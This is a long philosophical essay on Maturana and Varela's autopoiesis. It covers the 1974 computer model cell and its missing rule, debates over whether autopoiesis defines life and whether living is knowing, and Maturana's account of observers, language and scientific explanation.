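The definition depends on a distinction between organisation and structure, which Maturana himself said the essay did not draw with complete rigour. Organisation is the set of relations that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Structure is the parts and relations that realise it at a given moment. In *The Tree of Knowledge*, Maturana and Varela explained this with a toilet cistern. Its organisation is a relation between something that detects the water level and something that stops the inflow. Replacing a plastic float with a wooden one changes the structure, but it is still a cistern.

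A bacterium changes its structure all the time. It grows, and it makes different enzymes when its food changes from glucose to lactose. If its organisation changes, it stops being a living thing. Just after a bacterium bursts, nearly all its molecules are still there, but they no longer produce one another.

Maturana and Varela called systems that produce something other than themselves allopoietic. A printing press, for example, produces newspapers but not its own rollers. According to Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), they held that an observer sets the boundaries of such a machine by choosing what to count as its input and output. An observer can also describe a living thing as allopoietic when it serves some larger system. A brewer may treat yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, though the yeast is only making more yeast. For Maturana and Varela, the purpose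 belongs to the brewer's description and plays no part in how yeast works.

Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, complained that Maturana and Varela nowhere specify the relations that constitute the autopoietic organisation. He also found it unclear whether all cells share one such organisation or whether "autopoietic" describes a family of them. If there is only one, a bacterium and an amoeba are the same kind of thing with different structures. A theory of what life is can accept that, but it makes "organisation" a less precise concept than it first appears.

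### A cell on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented a computer model that they believed met the definition with as few ingredients as possible. (Ricardo Uribe is not the Gabriela Uribe of the pigeon experiments.) The model is a flat grid, like squared paper. Most of its squares hold a particle of substrate, the raw material, and one holds a catalyst. Particles called links appear only once the program is running. Particles move at random into neighbouring squares, and three rules govern what they turn into:

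- Composition: two substrate particles next to the catalyst fuse into one link, while the catalyst stays as it was.
- Bonding: neighbouring links join up. Each link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Decay: any link may spontaneously fall apart into two substrate particles, which breaks its bonds.

Bonded links do not move, and a chain of them blocks the catalyst and loose links but lets substrate through. A closed ring therefore works as a crude membrane, letting substrate in while keeping the catalyst and loose links inside.

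Battle (2024), in *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata*, ran a program based closely on Varela's algorithm and described one run step by step. The catalyst made its first link at step 1, and bonds had begun to form by step 3. At step 8 the ring was still open because the rules allow only obtuse angles between bonds, and one link's position kept it from joining its neighbour. At step 16 a link decayed, the remaining links formed new bonds, and the ring closed around the catalyst.

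Such a ring soon breaks, because its links decay like any others. But by then the catalyst inside has made more links from incoming substrate, and the ring has kept them from escaping. When a link in the wall decays, one of these loose links is likely to drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends. After enough repairs, the ring may contain none of its original links. The program has no rules about walls or repairs, and each particle responds only to what is near it.

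Rings sometimes form with no catalyst inside. Battle calls these "zombies", which look like cells but have nothing to replace a link when it decays. Even if a zombie's wall is identical to a working cell's when it closes, the zombie will eventually lose it.

### The missing rule

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, of Dublin City University, tried to rebuild the model. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and its published results. With Varela's permission, he examined unpublished documentation and FORTRAN IV source code, and found a rule that no description of the model had mentioned.

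Under a rule that McMullin and Varela (1997) named "chain-based bond inhibition", loose links do not bond with one another when they are next to a finished stretch of chain. Without this rule, the loose links trapped in a cell tend to bond with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so none are free to repair the cell's wall when it breaks. McMullin wrote a new program that kept only the general chemistry of the old algorithm. With the rule included, cells appeared spontaneously in the new model and maintained themselves.

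The 1974 claim was wrong as published, because a catalyst, bonding and decay did not produce the reported result. McMullin and Varela recovered the result by restoring the missing rule. They drew a lesson about publishing complete code, which is fair, but the episode also matters for the theory. Self-production in the model depended on an extra rule whose evident purpose was to keep spare links unbonded for repairs, so the model does not show that self-production arises easily from a few natural-looking rules.

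In Battle's own version, particles move through continuous space instead of on a grid, and the extra rule is omitted. He found that the system regulates itself to some extent. As bonds accumulate, less substrate reaches the catalyst and fewer links form, and when links decay, the supply recovers. But he measured quantities of material, not how long any ring lasted, so his results don't settle whether a cell can maintain itself for long without the rule.

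Even the repaired model may not meet the definition. The ring replaces its links, but nothing in the model makes the one catalyst, which is there at the start and never decays. The last point of the 1974 paper's six-point test for autopoiesis requires a system to produce all its other components as well as its boundary, except for permanent elements needed to produce the rest. Von Kamp thought this exception contradicted the circularity at the core of the idea, and concluded that the original model's cells are not autopoietic. McMullin (2000) had also come to doubt that his rebuilt system qualified. He could not tell whether autopoiesis was fundamentally harder to achieve than autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's production.

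In a living cell, the enzymes that drive the chemistry are themselves products of that chemistry. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats autopoiesis as its biological form. The 1974 model cell fails by that standard because the programmers supplied its only enzyme. Von Kamp built an extended version in which cells make their own catalysts, grow and divide, and argued that these do count as autopoietic. That seems right, though he had to add flexible membranes and several other new mechanisms, and the original was appealing because it had so few.

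### Does autopoiesis define life?

Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. The words "in physical space" exclude the ring on the grid, whose particles exist only because people interpret a program's output as particles. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* likewise concludes that the concept allows for artificial life made by biochemists but not for life inside a computer.

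Other answers to "what is life?" are usually lists. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, divides them into lists of ingredients, such as particular molecules, and lists of characteristics, such as growth, metabolism and evolution. Maturana had given up on lists because he could not tell when one was complete. Autopoiesis instead defines life by a single arrangement, and the obvious way to judge this definition is by which things it counts as living.

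On Maturana and Varela's view, viruses are not alive. A virus has a boundary, its protein coat, but the host cell makes the coat and copies the virus's genes. Many biologists would agree. Those who disagree usually point out that viruses evolve, which Maturana and Varela consider irrelevant to whether something is alive.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe opened their 1974 paper by criticizing modern biology for treating reproduction as a necessary feature of life. They held that a living system is "alive regardless of whether it reproduces or not". A mule, for example, is alive although it is sterile. An individual must also exist before it can reproduce, so the theory must explain the individual first. Evolution comes later still, since it requires a series of reproducing individuals.

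Many researchers on the origin of life take the opposite view and define life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. That definition fits the mule poorly, because a single animal does not evolve. But its supporters have good reason to include evolution, because a bacterium's machinery for making itself is far too elaborate to have arisen without a long history of reproduction and selection. Maturana and Varela are right that the individual comes first logically, but individuals as elaborate as a bacterium could exist only because simpler ones had already been reproducing. Maturana accepted that one cannot derive all of biology from autopoiesis without adding historical facts.

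Bacterial spores are more awkward for the theory. A spore can sit for years with almost no chemistry, so it does not "continuously regenerate" anything. Taken strictly, the definition implies that it is not alive until it germinates. One can answer that the spore keeps the capacity to produce itself, but then life depends on what a thing could do. Growth and reproduction, which Maturana wanted to keep out of the definition, are also capacities.

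Chemists have also tried to make the simplest system that fits the definition. In the early 1990s Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zürich worked with micelles, tiny balls of soap-like molecules. They supplied an oily compound that reacts slowly with alkaline water to make more soap. The soap molecules clump into micelles, which take up the compound and speed up the reaction, so more micelles form. Luisi also described a minimal cell with just two reactions, one that makes wall molecules and one that destroys them. If the rates match, the cell holds steady. If production is faster, it grows and may eventually divide. This supports Maturana and Varela on one point, because the cell reproduces through the same process that maintains it, running faster than maintenance requires.

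According to von Kamp, Luisi claimed that some self-reproducing micelles were alive. Few biologists would agree, since a micelle has no genes and barely any metabolism. Anyone who defines life as autopoiesis must either accept Luisi's claim or insist that a "network of processes" requires more than one or two reactions. Maturana and Varela did not specify how many.

The most serious omission in the 1974 model is energy. Substrate turns into links and links turn back into substrate indefinitely, without any energy supply. In real chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so without a supply of energy the links would settle into equilibrium with the substrate and the steady rebuilding would stop. A cell keeps going only because it couples the building of its parts to the breakdown of food or the capture of light. Later modellers added more realistic interactions, and *Modelling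 Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) places the 1974 model near the abstract end of the range of models.

Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno argued that a living system must control the flow of matter and energy through itself to maintain itself. Their work belongs to a wider tradition centered on biological autonomy. Varela had moved in this direction in 1979, when he called a system "autonomous" if its processes depend on one another in a closed network and mark the system off as a unit. He used "autopoietic" for autonomous systems that also produce their own components.

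Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, agree that the original theory is too abstract and leaves thermodynamics undeveloped. But they reject Tom Froese and John Stewart's charge that it treats the material of a living thing as irrelevant. Froese and Stewart read the theory through the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described machines as fixed parts that change state, whereas in a cell the parts themselves come and go. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis needs components that break down and that other components can transform, as molecules do, so it could not occur in just any material.

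This theory is better than the one in the 1974 paper, but it is longer, and its plausibility comes from chemistry that the original definition does not contain. Autopoiesis accurately describes what an active cell does from minute to minute, and it captures something that lists of traits miss. As a definition of life, however, it is too broad if it admits micelles, and it leaves unclear whether spores are alive. Von Kamp came to prefer theories of autocatalytic networks, but he thought autopoiesis still added something they lacked, an account of how a living thing marks itself off from its surroundings.

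### Self-production and knowledge

Even if the definition is right and every living thing is autopoietic, this alone implies nothing about what living things can know. The definition covers components, production and a boundary, none of which concerns knowledge, truth or representation. Maturana wrote that the notion "only characterizes living systems as autonomous entities".

A cell is "closed" in that it makes its own parts, but the state of those parts can still depend on what is outside the cell. Certain bacteria have a protein that sits on their DNA and blocks the genes for digesting lactose. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it pulls the protein off, and the cell starts making the enzymes that digest lactose. One biologist may say that the protein represents the presence of lactose, and another that lactose merely triggers a change. Both can fully accept the definition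 of autopoiesis, because the cell produces the protein, the enzymes and its membrane either way.

The theory of autopoiesis leads to a conclusion about knowledge only with a further premise about what knowing is. Maturana and Varela supplied that premise by identifying cognition with the operation of a living system. A biologist can accept their account of how cells make themselves and still think that bacteria know nothing.

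## Why do Maturana and Varela say that to live is to know?

The claim goes back to 1970, when Maturana wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition" and added that this holds for organisms with or without a nervous system. *The Tree of Knowledge*, published in English in 1987, puts it more briefly: "to live is to know". In the everyday sense of "know" this looks false, since few people would say that a bacterium knows anything.

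Maturana reached the claim that to live is to know by asking, in 1978, how anybody can tell that another creature knows something. He answered that we watch whether it acts successfully in some domain. A rat that knows the maze gets to the food, and a student who knows physics solves the problem. So he took successful action as the thing to explain and set aside questions about meaning, information and truth. He thought any other criterion would prejudge what cognition is.

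### What an organism can survive

In the 1978 paper, Maturana separated perturbations, which leave a system's organisation intact, from destructive interactions, which end it.

A living system's own structure determines how it responds to an event, so the same event can destroy one system and leave another alive. Penicillin blocks enzymes that bacteria use to build their cell walls. A growing bacterium keeps loosening its old wall to make room, cannot build the new one, and bursts. A dormant bacterium of the same strain often survives because it isn't building a wall, and a bacterium with an enzyme that splits penicillin keeps growing. In Maturana's terms, the drug selects one of the changes that the bacterium's structure makes possible. The cognitive domain of a living system is the set of all interactions it can enter without losing its organisation.

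Maturana also argued that a cell, by the way it is organised, implicitly predicts that an interaction that has happened once will happen again. The cell goes through a cycle of internal states, and each state needs certain outside conditions before the next can follow. For example, a bacterium that has been living on glucose is full of proteins for taking in and breaking down glucose, and these keep it alive only if more glucose arrives. If none does, the bacterium dies unless it can switch to another food.

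These predictions are about classes of interactions, because no event recurs exactly. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose but which his bacteria could not digest. For the bacterium, the two sugars belong to one class, although a chemist can tell them apart.

"Prediction" is a strong word for this, because the bacterium doesn't foresee anything. A car engine "predicts" petrol in much the same sense. But an engine is still an engine when the tank is empty, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself and falls apart if its supplies stop. The word therefore describes a real feature of cells, that they exist only as long as certain things keep happening to them, but it doesn't show that they expect anything.

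Maturana called a system cognitive if its organisation defines a domain in which it can act in ways that matter to its own maintenance, and he called the acting itself cognition. A bacterium swimming up a trail of sugar fits this description, and so does one that stays still and digests the sugar.

### Niche and environment

The definition of autopoiesis barely describes an organism's surroundings. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (2020) points out that early enactive work treats them merely as the background against which the cell stands out. Maturana's 1970 report went further by distinguishing an organism's niche from its environment. The niche consists of the classes of interactions that the organism can enter. The environment consists of what an observer can interact with and treats as the organism's setting. A microbiologist sees a labelled glass dish under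 a lamp, but the dish, label and lamp as such are not part of the bacterium's niche, which includes sugars, acids and warmth.

Maturana held that an organism's niche can include things that the observer has no access to, so he denied that the niche is the part of the environment that the organism notices. Naturalists watched bees for centuries before Karl von Frisch showed, in the late 1940s, that bees steer by the polarisation of light from the sky, which human eyes barely register. Maturana also held that some parts of a niche always lie beyond an observer's reach, even with instruments. He gave no argument for that, and von Frisch's success suggests that people can learn a good deal about niches unlike their own.

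The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. Maturana gave two examples in which the dog or person is wrong only by the standards of the people watching. In the first, a dog carries off a slipper to play with. Its owner may say that the dog doesn't know what slippers are for, but for Maturana it has correctly handled a toy. In the second, a student who is supposed to measure a tower with an altimeter uses the instrument's length to work out the height by geometry. The teacher may fail the student, but for Maturana the student has correctly solved a geometry problem.

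### The cat and the bird

Maturana held that a nervous system enlarges an animal's cognitive domain but does not create cognition. He gave the example of a cat looking at a bird. Each receptor in the cat's eye absorbs light, a physical interaction like those of any cell, but the cat's behaviour changes in response to the relations among the active receptors. If the bird hops sideways, its image falls on different receptors, but the relations stay much the same and the cat goes on stalking. Maturana wrote that without a nervous system "or its functional equivalent", an organism interacts only with physical and chemical events, not with the relations between them.

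Mingers (1991), in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela*, drops Maturana's qualification and says that organisms without a nervous system interact only with isolated events. That is wrong about bacteria. As *E. coli* swims, it compares the concentration of an attractive chemical over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it turns less often if the level is rising. A rise is a relation between events, so the bacterium must have something like the functional equivalent of a nervous system that Maturana allowed for. This makes the bacterium less different from the cat, which lends some support to Maturana's claim that nerve cells extended an ability that was already there.

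The cat's ability to catch birds is an example of structural coupling. It comes partly from the evolution of cats and partly from this cat's own life. Maturana held that instinct and learning operate alike in the present but differ in when the structure behind them arose.

Mingers says that thinking the environment caused us to adapt is as mistaken as thinking treetops caused giraffes. Maturana was more careful. He wrote that an animal's structure determines which events could affect it and how, but the structure of its surroundings determines which of those events happen. So on the usual account of the giraffe's neck, high leaves are part of the explanation.

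### Counting what a glider survives

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) chose an object simple enough that one could list everything it can survive, which would be impossible for a cat. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of cells that are either ON or OFF. At each step, an ON cell stays ON if two or three of its eight neighbours are ON, and an OFF cell turns ON if exactly three are. All other cells are OFF at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five ON cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

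Beer treated the glider as a toy model of an autopoietic system and left the proof that it qualifies to later work. He counted the OFF cells next to the five ON cells as part of the glider, because its next step depends on them. A glider defined this way has 24 other cells around it. Each can be ON or OFF, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings.

A glider has two shapes, which Beer called the wedge and the rocket, and each comes in four orientations and two mirror images. The rules work the same way in every direction, so he only had to test the surroundings of one wedge and one rocket. The glider had survived if the next step still contained a glider.

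The wedge survives 72,440 of the patterns and the rocket survives 22,496. Both survive 1,148 of these, so 93,788 patterns are survivable for at least one shape, and the other 16,683,428 destroy both. Beer sorted the survivable patterns into six classes, named after colours, by the state in which they leave the glider.

| Class | Shape that survives it | Number of patterns | Effect on the glider's course |
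|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | None; it does what it would do in empty space |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Reverses direction |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Keeps its direction but skips to a different state |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Reverses direction |
| Grey | Rocket | 15,456 | None; it does what it would do in empty space |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Direction flips left to right or top to bottom |

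Beer could also work out why each class contains the patterns it does. A brown pattern turns a wedge into a rocket heading back the way it came. One OFF cell in the glider must stay OFF during this change, and it has three ON neighbours within the glider and one neighbour outside. With exactly three ON neighbours it would turn ON, so the outside neighbour must also be ON. By similar reasoning, six other outside cells must be OFF, and another six can take only four patterns. The remaining 11 cells can each be ON or OFF, so there are 4 × 2¹¹, or 8,192, brown patterns.

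A person looking at the screen can tell all 8,192 apart, but they have the same effect on the glider. They are an exact example of what Maturana meant by a class of interactions. The classes don't resemble an observer's categories, like food or danger. Beer showed that they follow from what a glider needs to persist.

The study makes structural determinism look less one-sided than Maturana's wording suggests. Every blue pattern destroys a rocket but not a wedge, so the pattern alone does not determine the outcome. Neither does the wedge alone, since whether it goes on, turns back or disappears depends on the 24 cells around it. Beer says that glider and environment determine the next state together.

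Beer then let the surroundings evolve by the same rules in an otherwise empty grid, which is a small example of structural coupling. Of the 72,440 patterns that a wedge survives for one step, it survives only 4,458 for two steps and 2,241 for more than ten. For the gliders that lasted, anyone who knew the starting state could tell from the present state exactly which classes of perturbation the glider had met. Beer did not expect this to hold in every environment, but it shows that a system's own structure can shape all its responses while its state perfectly records certain outside events.

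Over 99 per cent of the patterns are fatal, but this figure is less meaningful because it treats all surroundings as equally likely, and in an actual run they aren't. The line between survival and destruction also depends on what counts as surviving. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived this line from the glider's organisation in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), but noted that it would shift if they counted a glider as surviving when it broke up and immediately re-formed.

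### Staying alive and doing better

Mingers thought it better to keep the conventional use of "cognition", in which it means acquiring and using knowledge and requires a fairly advanced nervous system. He said he would argue for this, but the paper contains no such argument. One possible argument is that Maturana's definition covers both a cat watching the gap where a mouse disappeared and the same cat digesting its dinner, and psychologists need a word for what only the watching involves.

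Other critics accept that bacteria are cognitive but deny that self-production is enough to make them so. Bourgine (2010) concludes that a system can be autopoietic or cognitive without being both. He defines a system as cognitive only if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within the limits of survival. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low would meet this definition, though it makes none of its own parts.

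*The embodied transcendental* (2013) describes Bourgine and John Stewart's model of the opposite case, a system that makes itself but has nothing in it that senses a condition and acts on it. A chemical seeps through a membrane, and the membrane's components turn it into repair material. As those components decay, holes open, and repair material that touches the edge of a hole fills it. The system collapses if the holes become too large or too numerous.

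Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compare a microorganism with a vesicle, a tiny closed membrane, that takes up a precursor and uses it to reproduce itself. They distinguish assimilation, the ordinary uptake of material, from accommodation, in which the organism itself adapts. They argue that life requires at least minimal cognition, which involves more than minimal autopoiesis, so autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient. This would avoid having to count Luisi's self-reproducing micelles as alive, but it would mean giving up Maturana and Varela's original definition. Damiano and Luisi, in *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, try to reduce the disagreement with Maturana and Varela by arguing that cognitive coupling with the environment was implicit in that definition. Maturana made the coupling explicit in his 1970 report, but the six-point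 test for autopoiesis doesn't include it, and a system can pass that test without adapting to anything.

Ezequiel Di Paolo made the most influential objection in 2005. A system is either autopoietic or it isn't, so autopoiesis gives an organism only one norm, survival, and cannot by itself make one survivable situation better for the organism than another. A bacterium in a weak sugar solution is as alive as one in a strong solution, yet it swims towards the stronger one. Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity, which Beer quotes him as defining as an organism's capacity "to regulate itself with respect to the boundaries of its own viability". On this view, an organism needs adaptivity to engage in sense-making, that is, to relate to its surroundings as good or bad for it.

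Beer replied that the extra ingredient may be unnecessary. Survivable perturbations leave a glider in different states, and these states differ in what the glider can survive next, which amounts to an implicit valuation. For example, Beer found that a glider in its wedge form can survive about three times as many patterns as one in its rocket form.

But the glider does nothing about the difference. In empty space it alternates between the two shapes whatever the risk, so only the observer ranks them. Di Paolo's point holds for both the glider and Bourgine and Stewart's model. Beer and colleagues gave a better reply in 2024, citing earlier work showing that an agent can stay within its limits by sensing an adequate stand-in instead of the limits themselves, though such behaviour may be more fragile. *E. coli* does this when it follows sugar, and Adler's D-fucose shows how the stand-in can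 fail. So an organism can be adaptive without sensing how close it is to death, but adaptivity is still something it may have or lack in addition to producing itself.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) allow that such additions may be departures from the original theory as well as extensions of it. "Departure" is the better word, because Maturana had ruled out any middle ground when he wrote in the 1978 paper that an organism "is either in structural coupling or in disintegration". *Living systems* (2015) compares the two approaches on whether living things differ enough from the rest of nature to need a vocabulary of purpose, agency and value. Enactive writers, who developed Varela's later work, think they do. Maturana thought that vocabulary belonged to an observer's description, like the brewer's purpose for the yeast.

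More recent work mostly agrees with Di Paolo. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) repeats the slogan "living is knowing" but argues that sense-making depends on several levels of regulation that monitor and adjust the conditions for survival. Few of the minimal systems that chemists and modellers have called autopoietic would meet that standard. Enactivists have also divided among themselves, and the first part of a 2026 thesis by Goncalves covers "the varieties of enactivism".

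### How much rests on the definition

Enactive writers and Maturana may not be using "cognitive" for the same sort of property. Enactive writers treat cognitive systems as a natural kind, a class that exists whether or not anybody has picked it out, as gold does. Maturana's theory can be read as treating them as a conventional kind, like weeds. A weed is a real plant, but whether it counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants. If observers attribute knowledge whenever they see effective action in a domain they have chosen, Di Paolo has proposed a stricter criterion for attributing it, rather than found a property of living things that Maturana missed.

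Villalobos (2013) used Maturana's theory to separate cognition, the natural behaviour of every living thing, from mind, which involves intentionality, the property of being about something. He argued that nothing in life as such corresponds to that property. This distinction keeps Maturana's broad use of "cognition" but makes it much less surprising that bacteria have it. Villalobos (2022) takes a compatible position in *The Concept of Mind and Cognition in the Autopoietic Theory*, arguing that the theory establishes no intrinsic, necessary link between life and cognitive or mental phenomena.

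Maturana's wording supports both readings. He said that observers judge cognition by effective action, but he also wrote flatly that living systems are cognitive systems, and he presented this as a discovery about what cognition is.

Beer remarks that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral name for the cognitive domain. Using that name would change none of the numbers in his study and none of the facts about penicillin, sugar and cats, but it would remove the conclusion that surviving an interaction is a way of knowing something. *Synthetic cell research* (2023) proposes exploring the "controversial thesis" that life is cognition by building minimal cells in the laboratory. Such experiments could show whether the simplest self-producing systems also regulate themselves, but whether self-production counts as cognition depends on what the experimenters decide to call cognition.

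Maturana would defend his definition by saying that we recognise knowledge by effective action. But a sign of something need not be the thing itself. Doctors recognise many infections by fever, and a fever isn't an infection. Suppose a man picks one of two glasses at random, and the other contains cyanide. He drinks and lives, so his action was effective, but he knew nothing about the glasses. A chemist may know exactly what cyanide does to a cell, although swallowing it is not an interaction she could survive.

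The equation of living with knowing rests largely on a definition, so it cannot support the claim that we have no knowledge of an independent world. If knowing means interacting and surviving, then knowing is not picturing the world, but only because the definition leaves picturing out. The biology is compatible with the view that bacteria and people both cope with their surroundings, and that people can sometimes also find out facts about the world, such as what is in the glass.

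Maturana answered the case of the chemist by saying that her knowledge of cyanide is what she can do with descriptions of it, such as writing a warning label or explaining the poison to a student, and that she stays alive while doing these things. This answer works only if he can explain how living systems come to make descriptions.

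## What follows from the claim that everything said is said by an observer?

Maturana had said that the chemist's knowledge of cyanide is what she can do with descriptions of it, so he needed to explain what a description is and how an animal comes to make one. His account starts from a sentence in the 1970 report: "Anything said is said by an observer." The observer, Maturana added, speaks to another observer, who may be the same person. The sentence is a truism by itself, but he went on to say that an observer is a human being and therefore a living system, so whatever is true of living systems is true of observers too. If a frog can respond only in ways that its own structure allows, the same is true of the biologist who studies it. In *Cognition*, Maturana called language both his instrument and his problem, because he had to use it to explain how any living thing came to have it.

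### Drawing a distinction

In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) holds that an observer's basic act is to draw a distinction, separating a thing from a background. Someone who picks out a duck on a pond also settles what counts as the duck's surroundings. She can treat the duck as a simple unity, a whole that swims and dives, or as a composite unity made of muscles and nerve cells. Maturana held that these two treatments give her two separate sets of phenomena, behaviour and physiology. She won't find diving among the cells, and she can't deduce one set from the other before she has seen them occur together. She makes the link between them herself, having observed both.

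She also sees the duck and the pond at once, which the duck does not, and she may say "it is diving to get food". For Maturana this purpose belongs to her description, as the brewer's purpose for the yeast does, and so do input and information. He said the same about history, because the duck's past explains how it came to have its nervous system, but only its present structure makes it dive. Like the dog with the slipper, a duck that dives where there is no food is wrong only by the observer's standards, and Maturana called a system's operation "necessarily perfect". An observer who knows too little to predict what the duck will do will say that it chooses.

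Maturana inferred too quickly that what an organism cannot perceive exists only in an observer's description. Two ships in fog can be on a collision course although neither crew knows about the other. Only somebody with a view of both, such as a radar operator on the coast, can describe the danger, but the ships will collide even if she never looks at her screen. The distance between a diving duck and its food likewise exists whether or not anyone describes it. Purposes are a harder case, and Maturana may be right that they exist only in descriptions.

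### Coordination before names

Maturana objected to the common view that words stand for things. He argued that language cannot have begun with naming, because people can make a word stand for a thing only by agreeing that it does, and they cannot agree without some earlier way of coordinating with one another.

Maturana began instead with two organisms that keep meeting and changing each other. After a while they respond to each other in ways that neither would have developed elsewhere. He called this pattern a consensual domain. A dog that fetches its lead when its owner picks up her keys shares such a domain with her. Keys have no natural connection with walks, so the signal works only because of the habits these two have formed.

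On this account, language begins when organisms coordinate their coordinations. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other's lifting without speaking. When one of them says "left", the word coordinates the adjustments they are already making. It triggers a change in the second person rather than transferring information into his head, and he moves as he does because both of them have used such words for years. If he answers "you say left when you mean right", he is picking out her way of distinguishing things, which Maturana would call observing. If she says "I always do that when I'm tired", she is picking out herself.

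Maturana (1988), in *Reality*, arranged these steps as orders of recursion, in which an operation applies to the results of its earlier use. He made observing the second order, the observer the third and self-consciousness the fourth, though later in the same paper he put the observer at the fourth. Objects arise in the course of these recursions. "Sofa" marks a cluster of things that people do together, such as sitting, lifting and selling, but using the word hides these activities, so the sofa seems to have come before them.

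It follows that language happens between people, as a waltz does. It needs brains but does not happen in them. It also follows that there is no "I" without others, since people come to distinguish themselves and one another in the same conversations. A person alone can still talk to herself, because past conversations have shaped her nervous system. Maturana thought that an animal without language knows its body only as people know theirs when they scratch an itch without thinking.

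Some evidence favours the social half of this. Maturana said that attempts to teach chimpanzees sign and token languages succeeded when the signs matched a range of distinctions that already mattered to the chimpanzee, and failed when they did not. The claim that self-awareness needs language is weaker. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, and when they woke up they used a mirror to find and touch the marks, although they had no language. Chimpanzees raised in isolation failed a similar test, which fits the idea that a self needs others.

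Maturana can reply that the chemist's warning label is a move in a consensual domain, and that it coordinates what other people do with the bottle. But villagers could coordinate just as well in using cyanide to sweeten their tea, until it killed them. The label differs from their recipe in how it relates to cyanide, and this relation is what people usually mean when they say that a description is *about* something. Coordination explains how the label affects its readers, but not how it relates to cyanide.

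### Where the observer comes from

Ernst von Glasersfeld agreed with most of this, but it took him more than a decade to work out how Maturana could derive the observer from biology without further assumptions. *Distinguishing the Observer* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) gives the interpretation he finally reached, that observers arise by distinguishing themselves. He compared this with Descartes, who found that he could doubt everything except his own doubting and concluded that he existed. Von Glasersfeld suggested that if Descartes had noticed that doubting rests on distinctions he made within his own experience, he might have said "by distinguishing, I create myself as observer".

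Von Glasersfeld still found a gap in Maturana's account. Maturana often wrote that we find ourselves immersed in language. To von Glasersfeld, this meant that a person must already be able to find herself, an ability that involves reflection and belongs to what he called consciousness. He wrote that Maturana supplies the ladder that a consciousness climbs to become an observer, but says nothing about where the consciousness came from.

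Memory raised the same difficulty. Maturana rejected stored representations but spoke of "re-living" an experience. Von Glasersfeld had no objection to that, noting that English uses "representation" both for a picture of something (*Darstellung* in German) and for something a person calls up in her own mind (*Vorstellung*), and that Maturana needed to reject only the first. But someone who says that she is re-living an experience has to recognise that she has had it before. To do this she must step out of the stream of experience for a moment and compare, which is reflection again. As far as von Glasersfeld knew, Maturana never dealt with the point. He proposed that observers generate their ability to reflect by distinguishing themselves as reflecting subjects. This doesn't help much, because making that distinction already looks like reflection.

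Fifteen years later, Maturana answered questions from von Foerster in *The origin and conservation of self‐consciousness* (Maturana Romesín, 2005; Romesín was his second surname). He described self-consciousness as a manner of living, and said that nobody can understand it without understanding human beings as emotional creatures who live in language. This restates where he thought self-consciousness belongs, and a reader could still ask von Glasersfeld's question.

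### Explaining lightning

Maturana's account of science rests on his account of the observer. He holds that a reformulation of an experience becomes an explanation when a listener accepts it. A child who asks how she was born, and hears that her mother made her in her belly, has an explanation if she stops asking. Listeners have different standards for accepting an explanation, and each standard defines a different kind of explanation. Scientists are people who accept an explanation only if it meets four conditions. Lightning, which is not Maturana's own example, shows how the conditions work.

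1. Somebody says what an observer must do to have the experience. She should stand in sight of a thundercloud, wait for a flash and listen for thunder.
2. Somebody proposes a mechanism that would produce this experience if it ran. Ice crystals and soft hail collide inside the cloud and exchange charge. The heavier hail carries negative charge towards the bottom, and the voltage grows until the air starts to conduct. The current heats a thin channel of air to nearly 30,000 degrees, so that it glows and expands violently, which makes the thunder.
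3. Somebody deduces other experiences from the mechanism, and says what to do to have them. If the cloud carries electric charge, a person who sets up a tall, insulated iron rod beneath it should be able to draw sparks from the rod. Benjamin Franklin proposed this test in about 1750.
4. Observers do this and have those experiences. In May 1752, at Marly near Paris, a retired soldier working for the naturalist Thomas-François Dalibard drew sparks from a rod some 40 feet high while a storm passed over.

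Franklin knew nothing about the ice, and later physicists had to test that part separately. Maturana added that the mechanism remains an explanation only as long as scientists observe everything they deduce from it. A believer who says that God throws lightning at the wicked has met the first condition and offered something like the second. But if someone deduces from this that lightning will spare churches, the deduction fails, because lightning does strike churches.

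None of the four conditions mentions a world independent of observers. In "Ontology of Observing", also published in 1988, in *Texts in Cybernetic Theory*, Maturana concluded that science neither needs such a world nor reveals one. He thought scientific explanations explain the experience of observers. He is right that Dalibard's soldier could follow his instructions without an opinion about realism, but that doesn't mean the sparks revealed nothing. The instructions for using a thermometer don't mention infections, yet people who follow them often discover infections.

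Maturana's earlier version was closer to realism. In *Biology of Language*, the scientist proposes a model of a system that she assumes produces the phenomenon. If her prediction succeeds, she maintains that the system matches the model in that respect. By 1988 Maturana had dropped the system under study from the conditions, leaving only the mechanism and the experience.

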